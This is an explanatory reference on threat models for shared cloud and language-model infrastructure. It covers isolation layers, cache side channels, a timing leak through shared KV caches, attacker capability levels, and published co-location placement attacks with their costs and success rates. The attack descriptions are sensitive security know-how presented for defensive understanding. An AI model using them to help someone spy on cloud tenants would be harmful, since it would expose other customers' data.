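# Security threat models for multi-tenant cloud and AI infrastructure

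## What do customers of a cloud share, and what is a threat model?

Cloud computing is the renting of processors, memory, storage and software over a network from a provider's pool of machines. Customers seldom get their own machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards institute, lists resource pooling as one of the five essential characteristics of a cloud. Pooling means that the provider serves many customers from the same resources and reassigns those resources as demand changes. Customers generally do not know exactly where their work runs. A tenant is a customer whose programs or data share a provider's infrastructure with those of other customers. Companies that offer AI models over the internet also run multi-tenant systems.

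Sharing a cloud puts strangers' programs close to each tenant's data. Layers of hardware and software keep tenants apart, but every layer has limits. Whether a weakness matters depends on who can reach it and what they could do with it. Security engineers use a threat model to state what they want to protect, what an attacker can do, which components they trust and which dangers they leave out.

### Why strangers end up on one machine

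The main reason for sharing hardware is cost. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the economics of Lambda, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running serverless functions. A serverless function is a small program that a customer uploads and the provider runs in response to events such as web requests, so the customer never manages a server. One function may need only 128 MB of memory, and a server may have a terabyte, so filling the server can take about 8,000 functions. Most of the time, many of them are idle. An idle function still occupies memory, which makes up roughly 40% of the cost of a typical server, but other customers' functions can use the processor time it leaves free.

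Providers therefore oversubscribe, promising more processor time than the machine has and expecting that not everyone will want it at once. If a provider's target is, for example, that functions get everything they need 99.99% of the time, it must own enough hardware for the 99.99th percentile of demand, while its revenue follows average demand. With N independent workloads, average demand grows in proportion to N, but its standard deviation grows only with √N. Suppose each workload uses one unit of processor time on average, with a standard deviation of two units. If total demand roughly follows a normal distribution, meeting the 99.99% target takes about 74% more capacity than average use for 100 workloads, but only about 15% more for 2,500.

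That saving depends on the workloads being unrelated. Programs from the same application, and to some extent from the same customer or industry, tend to be busy at the same time, and Agache and colleagues treat them as a single workload for this purpose. So the provider saves most by mixing unrelated tenants, who also have no reason to trust each other. Customers can avoid sharing by paying for a machine with no other customers on it, which AWS sells as Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts.

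### One request, from the network to memory

A call to a Lambda function first reaches a frontend, a fleet of servers that checks who is calling and whether they have permission. Any frontend server can take a call for any function, so all customers share this software and depend on its checks. A router then looks for a worker, a physical server that runs customer code, and prefers one that already has the function loaded. If no copy of the function is free, a placement service picks a server for a new copy. Customers also share the router and the placement service.

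The worker holds hundreds or thousands of compartments, which are commonly built in one of two ways. One is the container, a group of processes isolated by the operating system's kernel, the part that controls the hardware and allocates memory and processor time. Some kernel features limit what the processes can see, others limit how much they can consume, and a filter limits which system calls, or requests to the kernel, they can make. All the containers on a machine share one kernel. A strict filter is safer but breaks programs that need the forbidden calls. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. The developers of gVisor, a tool for isolating containers, describe a program behind such a filter as "only one system call away from host compromise". They put a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container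 and the host.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines, divides the real hardware among them and handles their access to anything outside them. Tenants in separate virtual machines each call their own kernel, but they still share the hypervisor and any host kernel under it. The hypervisor's size matters because more code leaves more room for flaws. QEMU, a program often used to supply a virtual machine's devices, has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker, which AWS wrote to do that job in Lambda, has about 50,000. Each Lambda function gets its own small virtual machine, so at this point the request leaves the software that all tenants share and enters a virtual machine that only this function uses. That machine stays up for later calls to the same function, for at most twelve hours.

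The processor underneath consists of several cores, each able to run a program independently. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), a single core runs two streams of instructions at once, and the two compete for its internal parts. Caches are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Each core normally has private level 1 and level 2 caches, and a group of cores shares a larger last-level cache, usually level 3. Reading from a cache is much faster than reading from main memory. A program can measure the difference, and many attacks between neighbours start from that measurement.

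The request's data ends up in main memory. The operating system and the hypervisor allocate memory in pages, fixed-size blocks that are typically 4 kilobytes on common processors, and keep tables that translate each program's addresses into physical locations. Two tenants can use the same memory chips without sharing any pages, but they can also share a physical page, for instance when the host keeps one copy of a file that both use or merges pages with identical contents to save space. Agache and colleagues recommend disabling merging and avoiding shared files in a public cloud.

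How much hardware tenants share varies even within one provider. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a fixed-performance virtual machine on EC2, the company's rental service, keeps its cores for as long as it runs on that host, and no other customer uses them during that time. One mid-sized type has eight cores with two threads each and 32 GiB of memory. Cheaper "burstable" machines may use the same core at different times, and the hypervisor clears leftover state at each switch. EC2 machines never share memory pages, but the smaller ones may share a last-level cache. Customers can detect cache sharing from the processor layout visible inside their machine, but they have to rely on the provider's statements for most of the rest.

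### GPUs and language models

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with a large number of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This suits AI models, whose computation consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A GPU in a data centre usually has its own memory and caches, and programs reach it through a driver, which is software that runs alongside the kernel. A provider can give a tenant a whole GPU, divide one among tenants, or let tenants take turns using it. Protections built for ordinary processors do not automatically extend to GPUs. Firecracker, for example, does not support GPUs; its developers started from existing Google code and removed the GPU driver.

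Serving a language model means keeping it loaded on GPUs and answering requests to it. A large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so a separate copy for each customer would be wasteful. Instead, one copy usually serves many customers, and the server processes several of their requests together in a batch. Many servers also keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that they can be reused when a new prompt starts with text the server has already processed.

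This sharing differs from Lambda's, where a virtual machine boundary separates different customers' functions. Here, two strangers' prompts may sit in the memory of the same program, with only that program's own code to keep them apart. Customers also send text and get text back, rather than running code on the machine.

### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a clinic rents a small virtual machine for its website, where patients book appointments and read their test results. A stranger rents another virtual machine, and the provider happens to put it on the same server.

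The clinic's threat model begins with its assets, the things worth protecting. They are the patients' records, the secret key that encrypts traffic to the website, the accuracy of the appointment list, and the website's availability when patients need it. The model then describes the attacker's capabilities. The stranger can run any program inside the rented machine, time its operations precisely, and visit the clinic's website, but has no password for the clinic's systems and no control over the host. The trusted components, which the clinic assumes will work correctly, are the processor, the hypervisor and the provider's staff. Finally, the model lists exclusions, dangers that the clinic has to deal with some other way, such as a thief in the data centre or a receptionist who gives away a password.

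*Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model more narrowly, as the attacker's assumed capabilities alone. The other parts are worth writing down because changing any one of them can change whether a system counts as secure. Under the model above, the clinic's defences have failed if the stranger recovers the website's key by timing a shared cache. If the model's exclusions included "timing of shared hardware", the same machines with the same leak would meet their specification.

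Published threat models contain such exclusions. Linux, the operating system kernel that much of the cloud runs on, got an official threat model only in May 2026. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, explained that it was added because automated tools were producing more and more security reports, most of which described ordinary bugs. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, states that one user should not be able to read another's private data, alter the kernel or bring the system down. The kernel's developers assume that the hardware, including its caches, behaves as specified. When it does not, they offer "best-effort measures" and no guarantee. They also do not treat leaks that work only in a noise-free laboratory, or attacks that need billions of attempts, as vulnerabilities.

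gVisor's developers likewise leave processor side channels out and assign them to the host kernel or the hardware. A tenant who runs gVisor on Linux therefore has two layers of protection and a guarantee against such leaks from neither. Agache and colleagues do include these attacks, on the view that no single layer can stop them all, and they combine several measures, among them turning SMT off. Even so, they leave leaks through power use and temperature to other parts of the system.

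The choice of threat model also affects speed, because many defences slow the machine down. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* describes settings that let administrators turn off processor defences according to who might attack whom. For example, an administrator who runs no untrusted virtual machines can turn off the defences that protect the host from its guests. But protecting guests from each other also requires protecting the host from them. The Linux kernel keeps a map of all physical memory, so a guest that can read the host's memory may be able to read other guests' data.

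### Side channels, covert channels, escapes and denial of service

Security engineers usually classify harm to an asset by which of three goals it violates. Secrecy, or confidentiality, means that only the right people can read the asset. Integrity means that only the right people can change it, and availability means that it is there when its owner needs it.

A side channel is an unintended effect, such as timing, from which an attacker infers a victim's data. AWS gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first character takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can find the password character by character. A password of eight lowercase letters then takes at most 208 different guesses, each repeated as often as needed to overcome timing noise, instead of up to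 209 billion. The program never outputs the password or gives a wrong answer. Side channels threaten the secrecy of data but don't let the attacker change it.

In a covert channel, the sender cooperates. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to an untrusted program and wants to stop the program from passing it to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the program can vary its load on the machine, and the owner can detect the changes in performance by running another program on the same computer. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will get the data through reliably as long as the program has any effect on performance. In the clinic's case, the sender might be a malicious booking plug-in that can read patient records but has no network access.

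Researchers often demonstrate a leak by first building a covert channel, in which the sender cooperates with the receiver, because this makes the experiment much easier. The speed they report depends on that cooperation. A victim doing ordinary work does not choose a clear signal or repeat it on request, so a fast covert channel does not by itself show that an attacker can steal a key.

In an escape, an attacker uses a software flaw to break out of a virtual machine or container and act on the host. The test in gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* is whether arbitrary code can run on the host machine. An escape can defeat all three of the clinic's security goals, because whoever controls the host can normally read the clinic's records, alter them or switch the website off. Patching the faulty code closes an escape, but a side channel may come from hardware that works as designed,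 and closing it can mean giving up some of the sharing.

Denial of service is an attack on availability, in which the stranger uses so much of a shared resource that the clinic's website slows down or stops. It can be hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use, since an innocent neighbour with a busy day has the same effect. Firecracker limits each virtual machine's disk and network traffic, which helps in both cases.

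## How can attackers be ranked by what they can reach?

The stranger in the clinic's threat model rents a virtual machine on the clinic's server. An attacker who visits with a browser can only use the website, while a rogue administrator at the provider may control the whole server. A defence against one of these attackers may do nothing to stop the others, so it helps to sort attackers by what they can reach before looking at particular attacks.

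### Four levels and one addition

| Level | What the attacker can do | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Service access | Only send requests to a service and observe the replies and their timing | A visitor to the website |
| Shared hardware | Run code on the victim's machine or accelerator, with no memory pages in common | A tenant on the same server |
| Shared memory | Run code on the victim's machine and map some of the same physical memory pages as the victim | The same tenant, if the host merges identical pages |
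| Host control | Control the hypervisor, the host's operating system or the management systems | A rogue administrator, or a tenant after an escape |

Attackers at the two middle levels are co-located with the victim, meaning both run on the same physical machine at the same time. An attacker with only service access is remote. Customers of a language model count as remote even when one GPU processes all their prompts, because the provider chooses the program that runs on it.

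Physical access, such as reading the memory chips or the wires that lead to them, is treated separately because an attacker can have it with any level or none. For example, a technician may have a key to the data centre but no password, and an administrator may have every password but work in another country. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of side channels in memory, instead divides attackers into local and remote, where local attackers have either physical or low-level access to the machine. That puts the clinic's neighbour in the same class as a thief in the data centre, although the two require very different defences.

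### What an attack requires

Each attack requires a set of capabilities, R, and each attacker has a set, C. The attack is possible only if C contains everything in R. An attacker with every required capability may still fail because the signal is too noisy to read.

In Flush+Reload, the attacker clears a shared item from the cache and later checks whether the victim has loaded it again. The attacker must be able to run code on the victim's machine, map a memory page that the victim uses, clear an item from the cache and measure very short times. AWS never shares memory pages between EC2 instances, so the attack is impossible there, however precisely the attacker can measure time. Prime+Probe, in which the attacker fills part of the cache and later checks what the victim has pushed out, remains possible under this policy because it doesn't need a shared page.

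A defence can also make an attack fail without removing any of the attacker's capabilities. Some proposed processors randomise where data goes in the cache, so that a neighbour can still run code and measure time but cannot easily tell which of the victim's data displaced its own. Such defences need more upkeep than removing a capability does. Hu and Lee (2023), in *Random and Safe Cache Architecture to Defeat Cache Timing Attacks*, note that when a cache scrambles addresses by encryption, an attacker can work out over time which addresses compete for the same space, so the processor has to keep changing the arrangement. Removing a capability stops every attack that needs it, including those not yet invented.

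Many capabilities vary in amount. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a study of language-model servers, gives its attacker a request budget. In any period of t seconds, the attacker can send at most b + rt requests, where b is the largest burst allowed and r is the sustained rate, both summed over all the attacker's accounts. If each account allows a burst of 20 requests, an attack that needs 50 at once takes three accounts. A provider that tightens its rate limits therefore has to consider how easily one person can open more accounts.

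A successful attack can also add to C. For example, an escape gives host control to a tenant with shared hardware. Moore and Zenla (2025) found in *Goldilocks Isolation* that container escapes usually involve a flaw in the kernel that the containers share. Their system, Edera, gives each tenant's containers a separate kernel on top of a hypervisor. An attacker who breaks that kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host.

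### Why some attackers cannot be ranked

One attacker outranks another if it can reach everything the other can and more, so it can carry out every attack the weaker one can. For example, an attacker that shares hardware and memory pages with a victim outranks one that shares only hardware.

Service access and shared hardware cannot be ranked against each other, because each lets an attacker attempt things that the other does not. A visitor to a website can send requests but cannot run code on the server. A neighbour on the same hardware may have no way to send requests to the victim's service, for instance if the victim runs a payroll database with no public address. The ranking is therefore a partial order, which means that it leaves some pairs unranked.

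Host control normally outranks both middle levels, because an administrator can start a virtual machine next to the victim's and map any memory page into it. A trusted execution environment weakens that advantage by using hardware protection that is meant to stop even the administrator from reading the victim program's memory, although the administrator still decides when the program runs. Host control also does not always include full access to the service, since an administrator may not have a patient's password for the website.

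So a defence against a powerful attacker does not necessarily stop weaker-looking ones. If the clinic pays for a machine with no other customers on it, there is no neighbour to attack from either of the middle levels. A visitor can still time the website's replies, and the provider's administrators still control the host.

### Reuse and contention

Hu and Lee sort cache attacks in another way, by whether they depend on reuse or contention. A reuse-based attack, such as Flush+Reload, detects whether the victim has already loaded an item that both parties can refer to. A contention-based attack, such as Prime+Probe, detects the victim's activity because both parties compete for a limited resource. The victim's activity often speeds up the attacker's measurement in reuse-based attacks and slows it down in contention-based ones, but this difference doesn't reliably distinguish them. In Flush+Flush,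 which is reuse-based, the attacker measures how long it takes to clear a shared item, and this takes longer if the victim has used it.

Attackers can learn more from a cache if they share software with the victim. A cache stores memory in small blocks called lines, often of 64 bytes, and each line can go only into a certain group of slots, called a set. According to *Timing Cache Accesses to Eliminate Side Channels in Shared Software* (2020), an attacker who shares software with the victim can learn which line the victim used. Without shared software, the attacker learns only the set, which many lines compete for. Randomising where lines are placed helps only against attackers without shared software, because those who share it don't need to know where the line sits.

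Researchers disagree about how to classify some attacks. In Evict+Reload, the attacker pushes a shared item out of the cache by loading a lot of other data, then checks whether the victim has brought it back. *On The Effect of Replacement Policies on The Security of Randomized Cache* (2023) calls this contention-based because of how the attacker clears the cache. *Timing Cache Accesses* groups it with Flush+Reload. The second grouping is more useful for choosing defences against neighbours, because both attacks fail unless the attacker and victim share a memory page.

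The table below combines reuse and contention with the attacker's location. Both distinctions are published, but the arrangement is this reference's own.

| | Reuse: has the victim already loaded this item? | Contention: is the victim using this resource? |
|---|---|---|
| **Co-located** | The attacker times access to an item on a page that both map, as in Flush+Reload. Requires shared memory. | The attacker checks whether the victim has displaced its data from a cache, as in Prime+Probe. Requires shared hardware. |
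| **Remote** | The attacker sends a text to a language-model service and infers from timing whether another customer recently sent it. Requires service access and a prompt cache shared between customers. | The attacker times its own requests in a queue that the victim also uses. Requires service access and a shared queue. |

Readers who know these attacks from processors, where reuse across tenants depends on shared memory pages, can easily miss the lower left cell. A remote customer of a language model maps no pages, but if the server shares its KV cache across customers, the cache provides the shared data instead. Turning off page merging on the host would not prevent this. The victim does not have to be online during the attack, since providers describe keeping cached prompts for about five minutes to 24 hours.

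In the lower right cell, Sun and Xiao cite earlier work in which packets queued behind a victim's packets reveal when the victim sends a burst. They also cite an attack in which the timing of the replies an attacker receives shows how full a language-model server's KV cache is, which helps the attacker time a denial of service.

Sun and Xiao's attack fits partly in both columns. When a stored result saves the server work on one of the attacker's requests, other requests in the same queue finish earlier, and the attacker notices this. The attack belongs under reuse because the attacker learns whether a particular text was stored.

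### Sorting by hardware instead

Researchers who study processors often need finer categories. Ge (2019), in *Principled Elimination of Microarchitectural Timing Channels through Operating-System Enforced Time Protection*, reviewed the published timing attacks, building on a taxonomy Ge had developed with colleagues. The taxonomy classifies attacks by how widely programs share the exploited part and by how attacker and victim overlap in time. The part may serve two simultaneous threads on a core, all the programs that use one core, all the cores on a chip, or the whole machine. The attacker and victim may run at the same time on one core, take turns on it, or run at the same time on different cores.

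The axes are related. Attacks on parts inside a core tend to reveal the finest detail, while attacks on the connections that serve the whole machine mostly detect or cause congestion. An attacker can take turns with the victim in using a cache, because it keeps traces of what ran earlier, but has to use a connection at the same time as the victim because it keeps no such traces.

All of this falls within the single level called shared hardware, which hides differences that matter in practice. A neighbour who shares only a last-level cache, as on some EC2 machines, cannot attack the parts inside a core, and Ge's taxonomy shows which attacks remain. But it groups Flush+Reload with Prime+Probe when both target a last-level cache from another core, although a ban on shared pages stops only Flush+Reload. It also omits the remote customer, the software flaw and the rogue administrator.

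Ge says competition for limited hardware is the underlying cause of these channels. That explains channels based on contention better than those based on reuse. If caches were unlimited, one user's data would never push out another's, so Prime+Probe would have nothing to measure. But a cached item would still load faster for the second user who requested it, so reuse would still leak information.

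Neither arrangement can guarantee a complete list of attacks. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2016) points out that any internal state that depends on what ran before and affects the speed of what runs next may form a timing channel unless someone acts to close it. Examples include caches and the circuits that predict a program's next step. A threat model that lists only known channels will therefore go out of date sooner than one based on the attacker's ability to run code on the same core.

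### What Edera and Tyche trust and exclude

Two systems published in 2025 show how far threat models can differ. In Moore and Zenla's threat model for Edera, the attacker rents a zone, a virtual machine for containers, and has full administrator rights inside it. The attacker succeeds by getting into another zone, the hypervisor or the zone that manages the machine, or by viewing another zone's memory, processor use or other information. Moore and Zenla exclude physical attacks, tampering with the hypervisor or managing zone before delivery, and side channels. They aim to protect the machine's operator, among others.

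In *Tyche*, Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that both the provider and the tenants may be hostile, but trust the hardware and a small program called a security monitor. The monitor, also named Tyche, runs with the machine's highest privileges and controls which software can use which memory, cores and devices. The provider's hypervisor and the tenants' programs both run under its control. The model therefore covers an attacker who controls the hypervisor, but not one who controls the monitor.

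Tyche's developers, like Edera's, exclude physical attacks. They also leave side channels largely aside, because Tyche does not track the processor's shared internal state, although it clears some of that state when switching between programs. They say the existing system would also work with separate cores for each tenant and with cache colouring, which means choosing each tenant's memory so that it lands in a different part of the cache. On availability, they accept that an attacker could use up the monitor's memory and block the creation of new protected areas, and that a provider can always switch the machine off.

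Moore and Zenla give a different reason for leaving side channels out, calling them "unavoidable on shared infrastructure". Ge's findings partly support this. Every processor tested, both x86 and Arm, had some internal state that software had no documented way to divide between tenants, so some channels could not be closed. But Ge also built protections into seL4, a small operating system kernel, and found them highly effective as far as the hardware allowed, with small to negligible slowdown. Closing every channel may have been impossible on those processors, but that is a weak reason to leave them all open.

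The exclusion also fits poorly with Edera's own definition of success. Timing a shared cache is outside the model, yet a neighbour who uses it to work out another zone's processor use has obtained information that the model protects. Edera's optimisations also include shared read-only kernel pages. If zones of different tenants map the same pages, a neighbour moves up from shared hardware to shared memory, and reuse-based attacks on the kernel code in those pages become possible in principle.

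Exclusions like these can make a system look safer than it is. Moore and Zenla advertise "strong isolation", and a customer who skips the threat model could easily assume that covers timing attacks. But deleting the exclusion from the paper would leave the channel open and make it harder to notice. Unstated exclusions do more damage, as Sun and Xiao found when they collected the threat models of twelve published defences for language-model caches. None of the models covered how the time saved by a stored result affects other requests. Several defences aimed to disguise the reply to the request that used the stored result, but the saved time still changed the timing of the requests queued behind it. Even when Sun and Xiao tested a perfect version of that disguise, one attempt was almost always enough to tell whether a text was stored.

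A customer can check a stated exclusion by asking what the excluded attack requires and whether anyone hostile could meet those requirements. If the clinic runs Edera on its own machine, excluding side channels matters little, because a stranger would have to break into one of the clinic's programs before running code there. On a shared machine, the clinic would need an assurance from someone else, such as a statement from the provider about which cores, caches and memory pages its customers share.

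## How hard is it to get onto the same machine as a victim?

In the clinic's threat model, the provider happened to put the stranger's virtual machine on the clinic's server. An attacker targeting a particular victim has to make this happen in a cloud with thousands of servers. The attacker must get a program onto the victim's machine (placement) and confirm that it is there (verification). Providers don't tell customers who their neighbours are, so an attacker who cannot verify placement may spend hours timing the wrong machine's cache.

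### Mapping Amazon's cloud

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues studied both parts on EC2. They assumed that Amazon and its infrastructure were trustworthy and that the attacker was an ordinary customer who could rent many virtual machines. EC2's US region then had three zones and five sizes of Linux virtual machine.

The researchers rented 20 machines of each size in each zone and found that internal network addresses varied predictably with zone and size. EC2 also let any customer translate a website's public address into its internal one. An attacker could therefore work out the zone and size of a victim's virtual machine and rent one of the same size in the same zone.

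All traffic from a virtual machine passed first through a management program on its host, so two virtual machines with the same management address on their network routes were probably on the same host. The researchers checked this by having pairs of their own machines signal to each other by slowing down a shared disk. Five-bit messages arrived intact in 60 of 62 attempts, and the other two had one wrong bit each.

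Launching many machines without trying to time the launches worked moderately well. Over 18 days, 1,785 attacker machines shared a physical host with 141 of 1,686 targeted web servers, or 8.4%. The attacker machines ran on only 78 physical hosts because EC2 kept reusing the same ones, and the first 510 launches reached 90% of those 141 servers.

Launching attacker machines soon after the victim's worked much better, because EC2 often put virtual machines that different customers started at about the same time on the same host. In each of 30 trials, the researchers started one victim and, within about five minutes, 20 attacker machines. At least one attacker machine shared the victim's host in 12 trials, or 40%. Running 20 small machines for an hour cost $2. In a longer experiment, waiting two days after the victims' launch did not lower the success rate. An attacker might even trigger the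 victim's launch by sending it traffic, since many services add machines automatically when traffic rises.

The 40% applies to recently started victims on hosts with room for another virtual machine. No host appeared to take more than eight small virtual machines, and an attacker cannot land on a full host. Ristenpart and colleagues suspected that a full host was why they failed to land alongside a demonstration server run by the company rPath, even after several rounds of launches. They had landed alongside another rPath server earlier.

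### After providers hid their networks

Six years later, the old verification methods no longer worked reliably. Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds*, traced this to several changes. Providers had moved customers into virtual private clouds, which hide each customer's internal addresses from the others. Many virtual machines no longer used a local disk. Some servers also had two processors with separate last-level caches, so cache tests missed some neighbours.

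The researchers turned to the memory bus, the path between processors and main memory. Certain operations make a processor lock the bus briefly, which slows memory access for every program on the machine. If one virtual machine causes these locks and another slows down, the two are running on the same physical machine.

This also works on an uncooperative victim that runs a public service. The attacker causes the locks and times the service's replies from elsewhere. In a test on EC2 with three web servers, one of which shared a machine with the attacker, the average reply time rose from 4.66 to 10.6 milliseconds. With nine web servers sharing the traffic, the slowdown was too small to be useful.

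The researchers launched virtual machines from two accounts on EC2, Google Compute Engine and Microsoft Azure between December 2014 and February 2015, and compared their placement with random placement across 1,000 hosts. Such a small pool overstates an attacker's chances under random placement, since even Amazon's smallest reported data centres had about 50,000 servers. With random placement, at least one of ten attacker machines would share a host with one of ten victims about 10% of the time. On Azure, when attacker and victim batches of equal size were launched together, at least one pair shared a host in 90 to 100% of runs.

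On EC2, by contrast, virtual machines launched at the same moment never shared a host. But when the launches were five minutes apart, 20 attacker machines had an 88% chance of sharing a host with at least one of 20 victim machines, compared with 33% under random placement. Across the three clouds, a run cost between 14 cents and about $8. Under random placement, matching the best strategies would have taken 688 attacker machines instead of ten and cost about $114 more.

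These rates are not directly comparable with the 40% from 2009, because sharing a machine with any one of 10 or 20 victims is easier than sharing one with a particular victim. Varadarajan and colleagues also used only one victim account per cloud and at most nine runs per configuration. Still, Xu, Wang and Wu (2015), in *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, independently found another way to co-locate with victims despite EC2's private networks.

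### Serverless platforms

Serverless customers have less control over where their programs run, because the platform starts, moves and stops those programs. *Everywhere All at Once* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) studied Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' containers on demand. Cloud Run used gVisor by default to hide details of the host, but programs could still read a processor counter that starts at zero when the machine boots and use it to calculate the boot time. Two containers that calculated the same boot time, to the nearest second, were almost always on the same machine.

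The researchers confirmed which containers shared a machine by having them compete for the processor's random number generator. Because they already knew the likely groups, they could test 800 containers by group in one or two minutes for $1 to $3. Testing every pair would have taken 319,600 tests, nearly nine hours and about $645.

Cloud Run tended to keep each account's containers on a preferred set of hosts, about 75 for 800 containers in one data centre. Different accounts usually had different sets, so an attacker could launch thousands of containers and never share a host with the victim. But when a service had been in heavy demand during the previous half hour or so, Cloud Run spread its containers to additional hosts. The attacker reached more than half of the known hosts in each data centre by creating such demand for six services.

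The table shows the average share of a victim's 100 containers that had an attacker's container on the same host.

| Data centre | Victim account | Simple launch of 4,800 containers | Launch that exploits load balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | A | 0% | 97.7% |
| us-east1 | B | 0% | 99.7% |
| us-central1 | A | 0% | 61.3% |
| us-central1 | B | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| us-west1 | A | 100% | 100% |
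| us-west1 | B | 0% | 100% |

The second strategy always reached at least one victim container, but that is easier when the victim has 100 of them. The shares in the table are a better guide to the risk for a service with a single container. They changed little when the researchers varied the number of victim containers between 20 and 200. On Cloud Run's newer environment, which uses virtual machines, the shares ranged from 40.7% to 97.3%.

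Setting up the attack cost $23 to $27 per data centre. That doesn't include obtaining a suitable account, since cloud providers often limit new accounts to ten containers per service and raise the limit only after months of steady use. In August 2023, Zhao and colleagues reported their findings, which Google classified as an abuse risk.

The closest thing to a replication was done on Azure Functions, Microsoft's serverless service. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) ran one victim function and 64 attacker functions from separate accounts. The attacker reached at least one of the victim's hosts in all five attempts, and all the Azure experiments cost less than $25 in total. The researchers used matching boot times to identify shared hosts, which is less direct evidence than a contention test. Microsoft did not classify the finding as a vulnerability and said it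 already had defences against side channels. Shao and colleagues replied that those defences address a later step of the attack.

### Copying the victim's requirements

Some platforms let customers influence placement directly. On Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, a customer can request a machine that has a certain type of disk or one that isn't running certain programs. The scheduler, which chooses a machine for each program, discards unsuitable machines and scores the rest.

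*REPTTACK* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can get onto a victim's machine by copying the victim's scheduling requirements, because the scheduler then narrows both programs down to the same few machines. On a 40-machine Kubernetes cluster, a single attacker program landed on its victim's machine up to 60% of the time. The rate rose with the number of requirements that customers used.

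The experiment assumed the attacker knew or could guess those requirements, which is easier when the victim runs well-known software. It also used a cluster far smaller than a public cloud. On Cloud Run, Zhao and colleagues found that copying the victim's processor and memory settings made no significant difference.

### One named victim or any neighbour

An attacker who wants a particular clinic's records has to find that clinic's server. Ristenpart and colleagues distinguished this attacker from one who will take any suitable victim. The second kind hardly needs to look for a particular machine, because shared machines normally host other customers. If those customers hold nothing of interest, the attacker can give up the machine and rent space on another. The researchers' 8.4% success rate in 2008 would be poor odds for someone who wanted one particular website, but it put them on the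 same machines as 141 web servers.

An attacker who will accept any victim can also verify co-location more easily, since they only have to notice that some neighbour is doing something worth watching. The remaining difficulty is that they may not know what software the neighbour runs. Hiding network addresses makes a specific victim harder to find but does little to stop this attacker.

Sceptics have argued that placement is the main obstacle. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) called getting two virtual machines onto one host "non-trivial", but cited the 2015 study as evidence that it could be done. Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *Researchers show how side-channel attacks can be used to steal encryption keys* (2015) credited Amazon and other providers with making attacks on their clouds harder.

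Private networks defeated the first methods of verifying co-location, and simple launches on Cloud Run failed to reach any victim's machine in four of the six cases. But researchers then found new methods that cost tens of dollars at most to run. Those figures exclude the skill and time needed to work out how a scheduler behaves, which could deter a casual attacker but probably not a well-funded one. Once on the same machine, an attacker still has to extract a secret such as a cryptographic key, which is often harder than co-locating.

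### What placement policies remove, and what they cost

Random placement prevents an attacker from targeting a victim's machine, for example by launching soon after the victim, but it does not keep customers on separate machines. Varadarajan and colleagues used it as their secure baseline, while Shao and colleagues called fully random scheduling unsafe because an attacker who launches enough functions will eventually reach almost every host. In their simulation, one customer's functions reached 981 of 1,000 servers. Both views can be true, because random placement makes a small attack less likely to succeed but leaves a large one practical. It also slows function startup, because functions land less often on a server that already has them loaded.

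Adding a little randomness to scheduling can help when attackers copy a victim's requirements. In simulation, Fang and colleagues had the scheduler ignore 5% of its requirement checks, and the co-location rate fell from 50% to about 10%. However, only about 55% of programs got a machine that met all their requirements. The researchers considered this acceptable because they would exempt requirements that a program needs to run correctly.

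Another option is to move programs between machines from time to time. Atya, Qian and colleagues call such migration an effective countermeasure in *Malicious Co-Residency on the Cloud*. But Fang and colleagues found that when the scheduler kept following customers' requirements, frequent moves increased the share of victims that spent at least 80% of their time on the same machine as an attacker. Moving programs to any machine at random reduced that share but broke some requirements.

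A cloud provider can limit how many machines one customer's workloads reach. Cloud Run's use of preferred hosts had this effect until heavy demand pushed containers onto other hosts. In 2009, EC2 also limited each account to 20 virtual machines, but Ristenpart and colleagues considered it trivial to open more accounts.

Shao and colleagues propose a scheduler called Double-Dip, which reuses servers where a customer is already active and otherwise picks the server with the fewest different customers. In simulations with 100 servers, attackers with ten accounts succeeded 11.8% of the time under Double-Dip and 78.1% under a scheduler modelled on Cloud Run's. With 50 accounts, they succeeded 30.6% of the time under Double-Dip. Double-Dip had little effect on speed. In the largest test, the share of calls that found their function already loaded differed by 0.39% between the two schedulers.

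The choice of scheduler also changed the chance of co-location by orders of magnitude in *Kumo* (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026), which simulated identical workloads under different schedulers. The schedulers were simplified, so the results do not predict the risk on any commercial cloud.

Only dedicated hosts rule out co-location with other customers. Shao and colleagues estimated the price for a service that handles 30 million requests a year, each taking a fifth of a second. On AWS, it would cost about $17 a month as a serverless function and at least $323 on a dedicated host. On Azure, the figures were $33 and $444. Unlike a serverless function, a single host also cannot expand when traffic surges.

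Renting physical machines that no other customer can use costs large customers proportionally much less than small ones. Ristenpart and colleagues argued that, with good planning, a customer need never pay for more than one extra host per type of virtual machine, because only the last host has to be partly empty. A company that fills 100 hosts would therefore pay at most about 1% more, while a clinic with one small website would have to rent a whole server.

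## What can an attacker learn when memory pages are shared?

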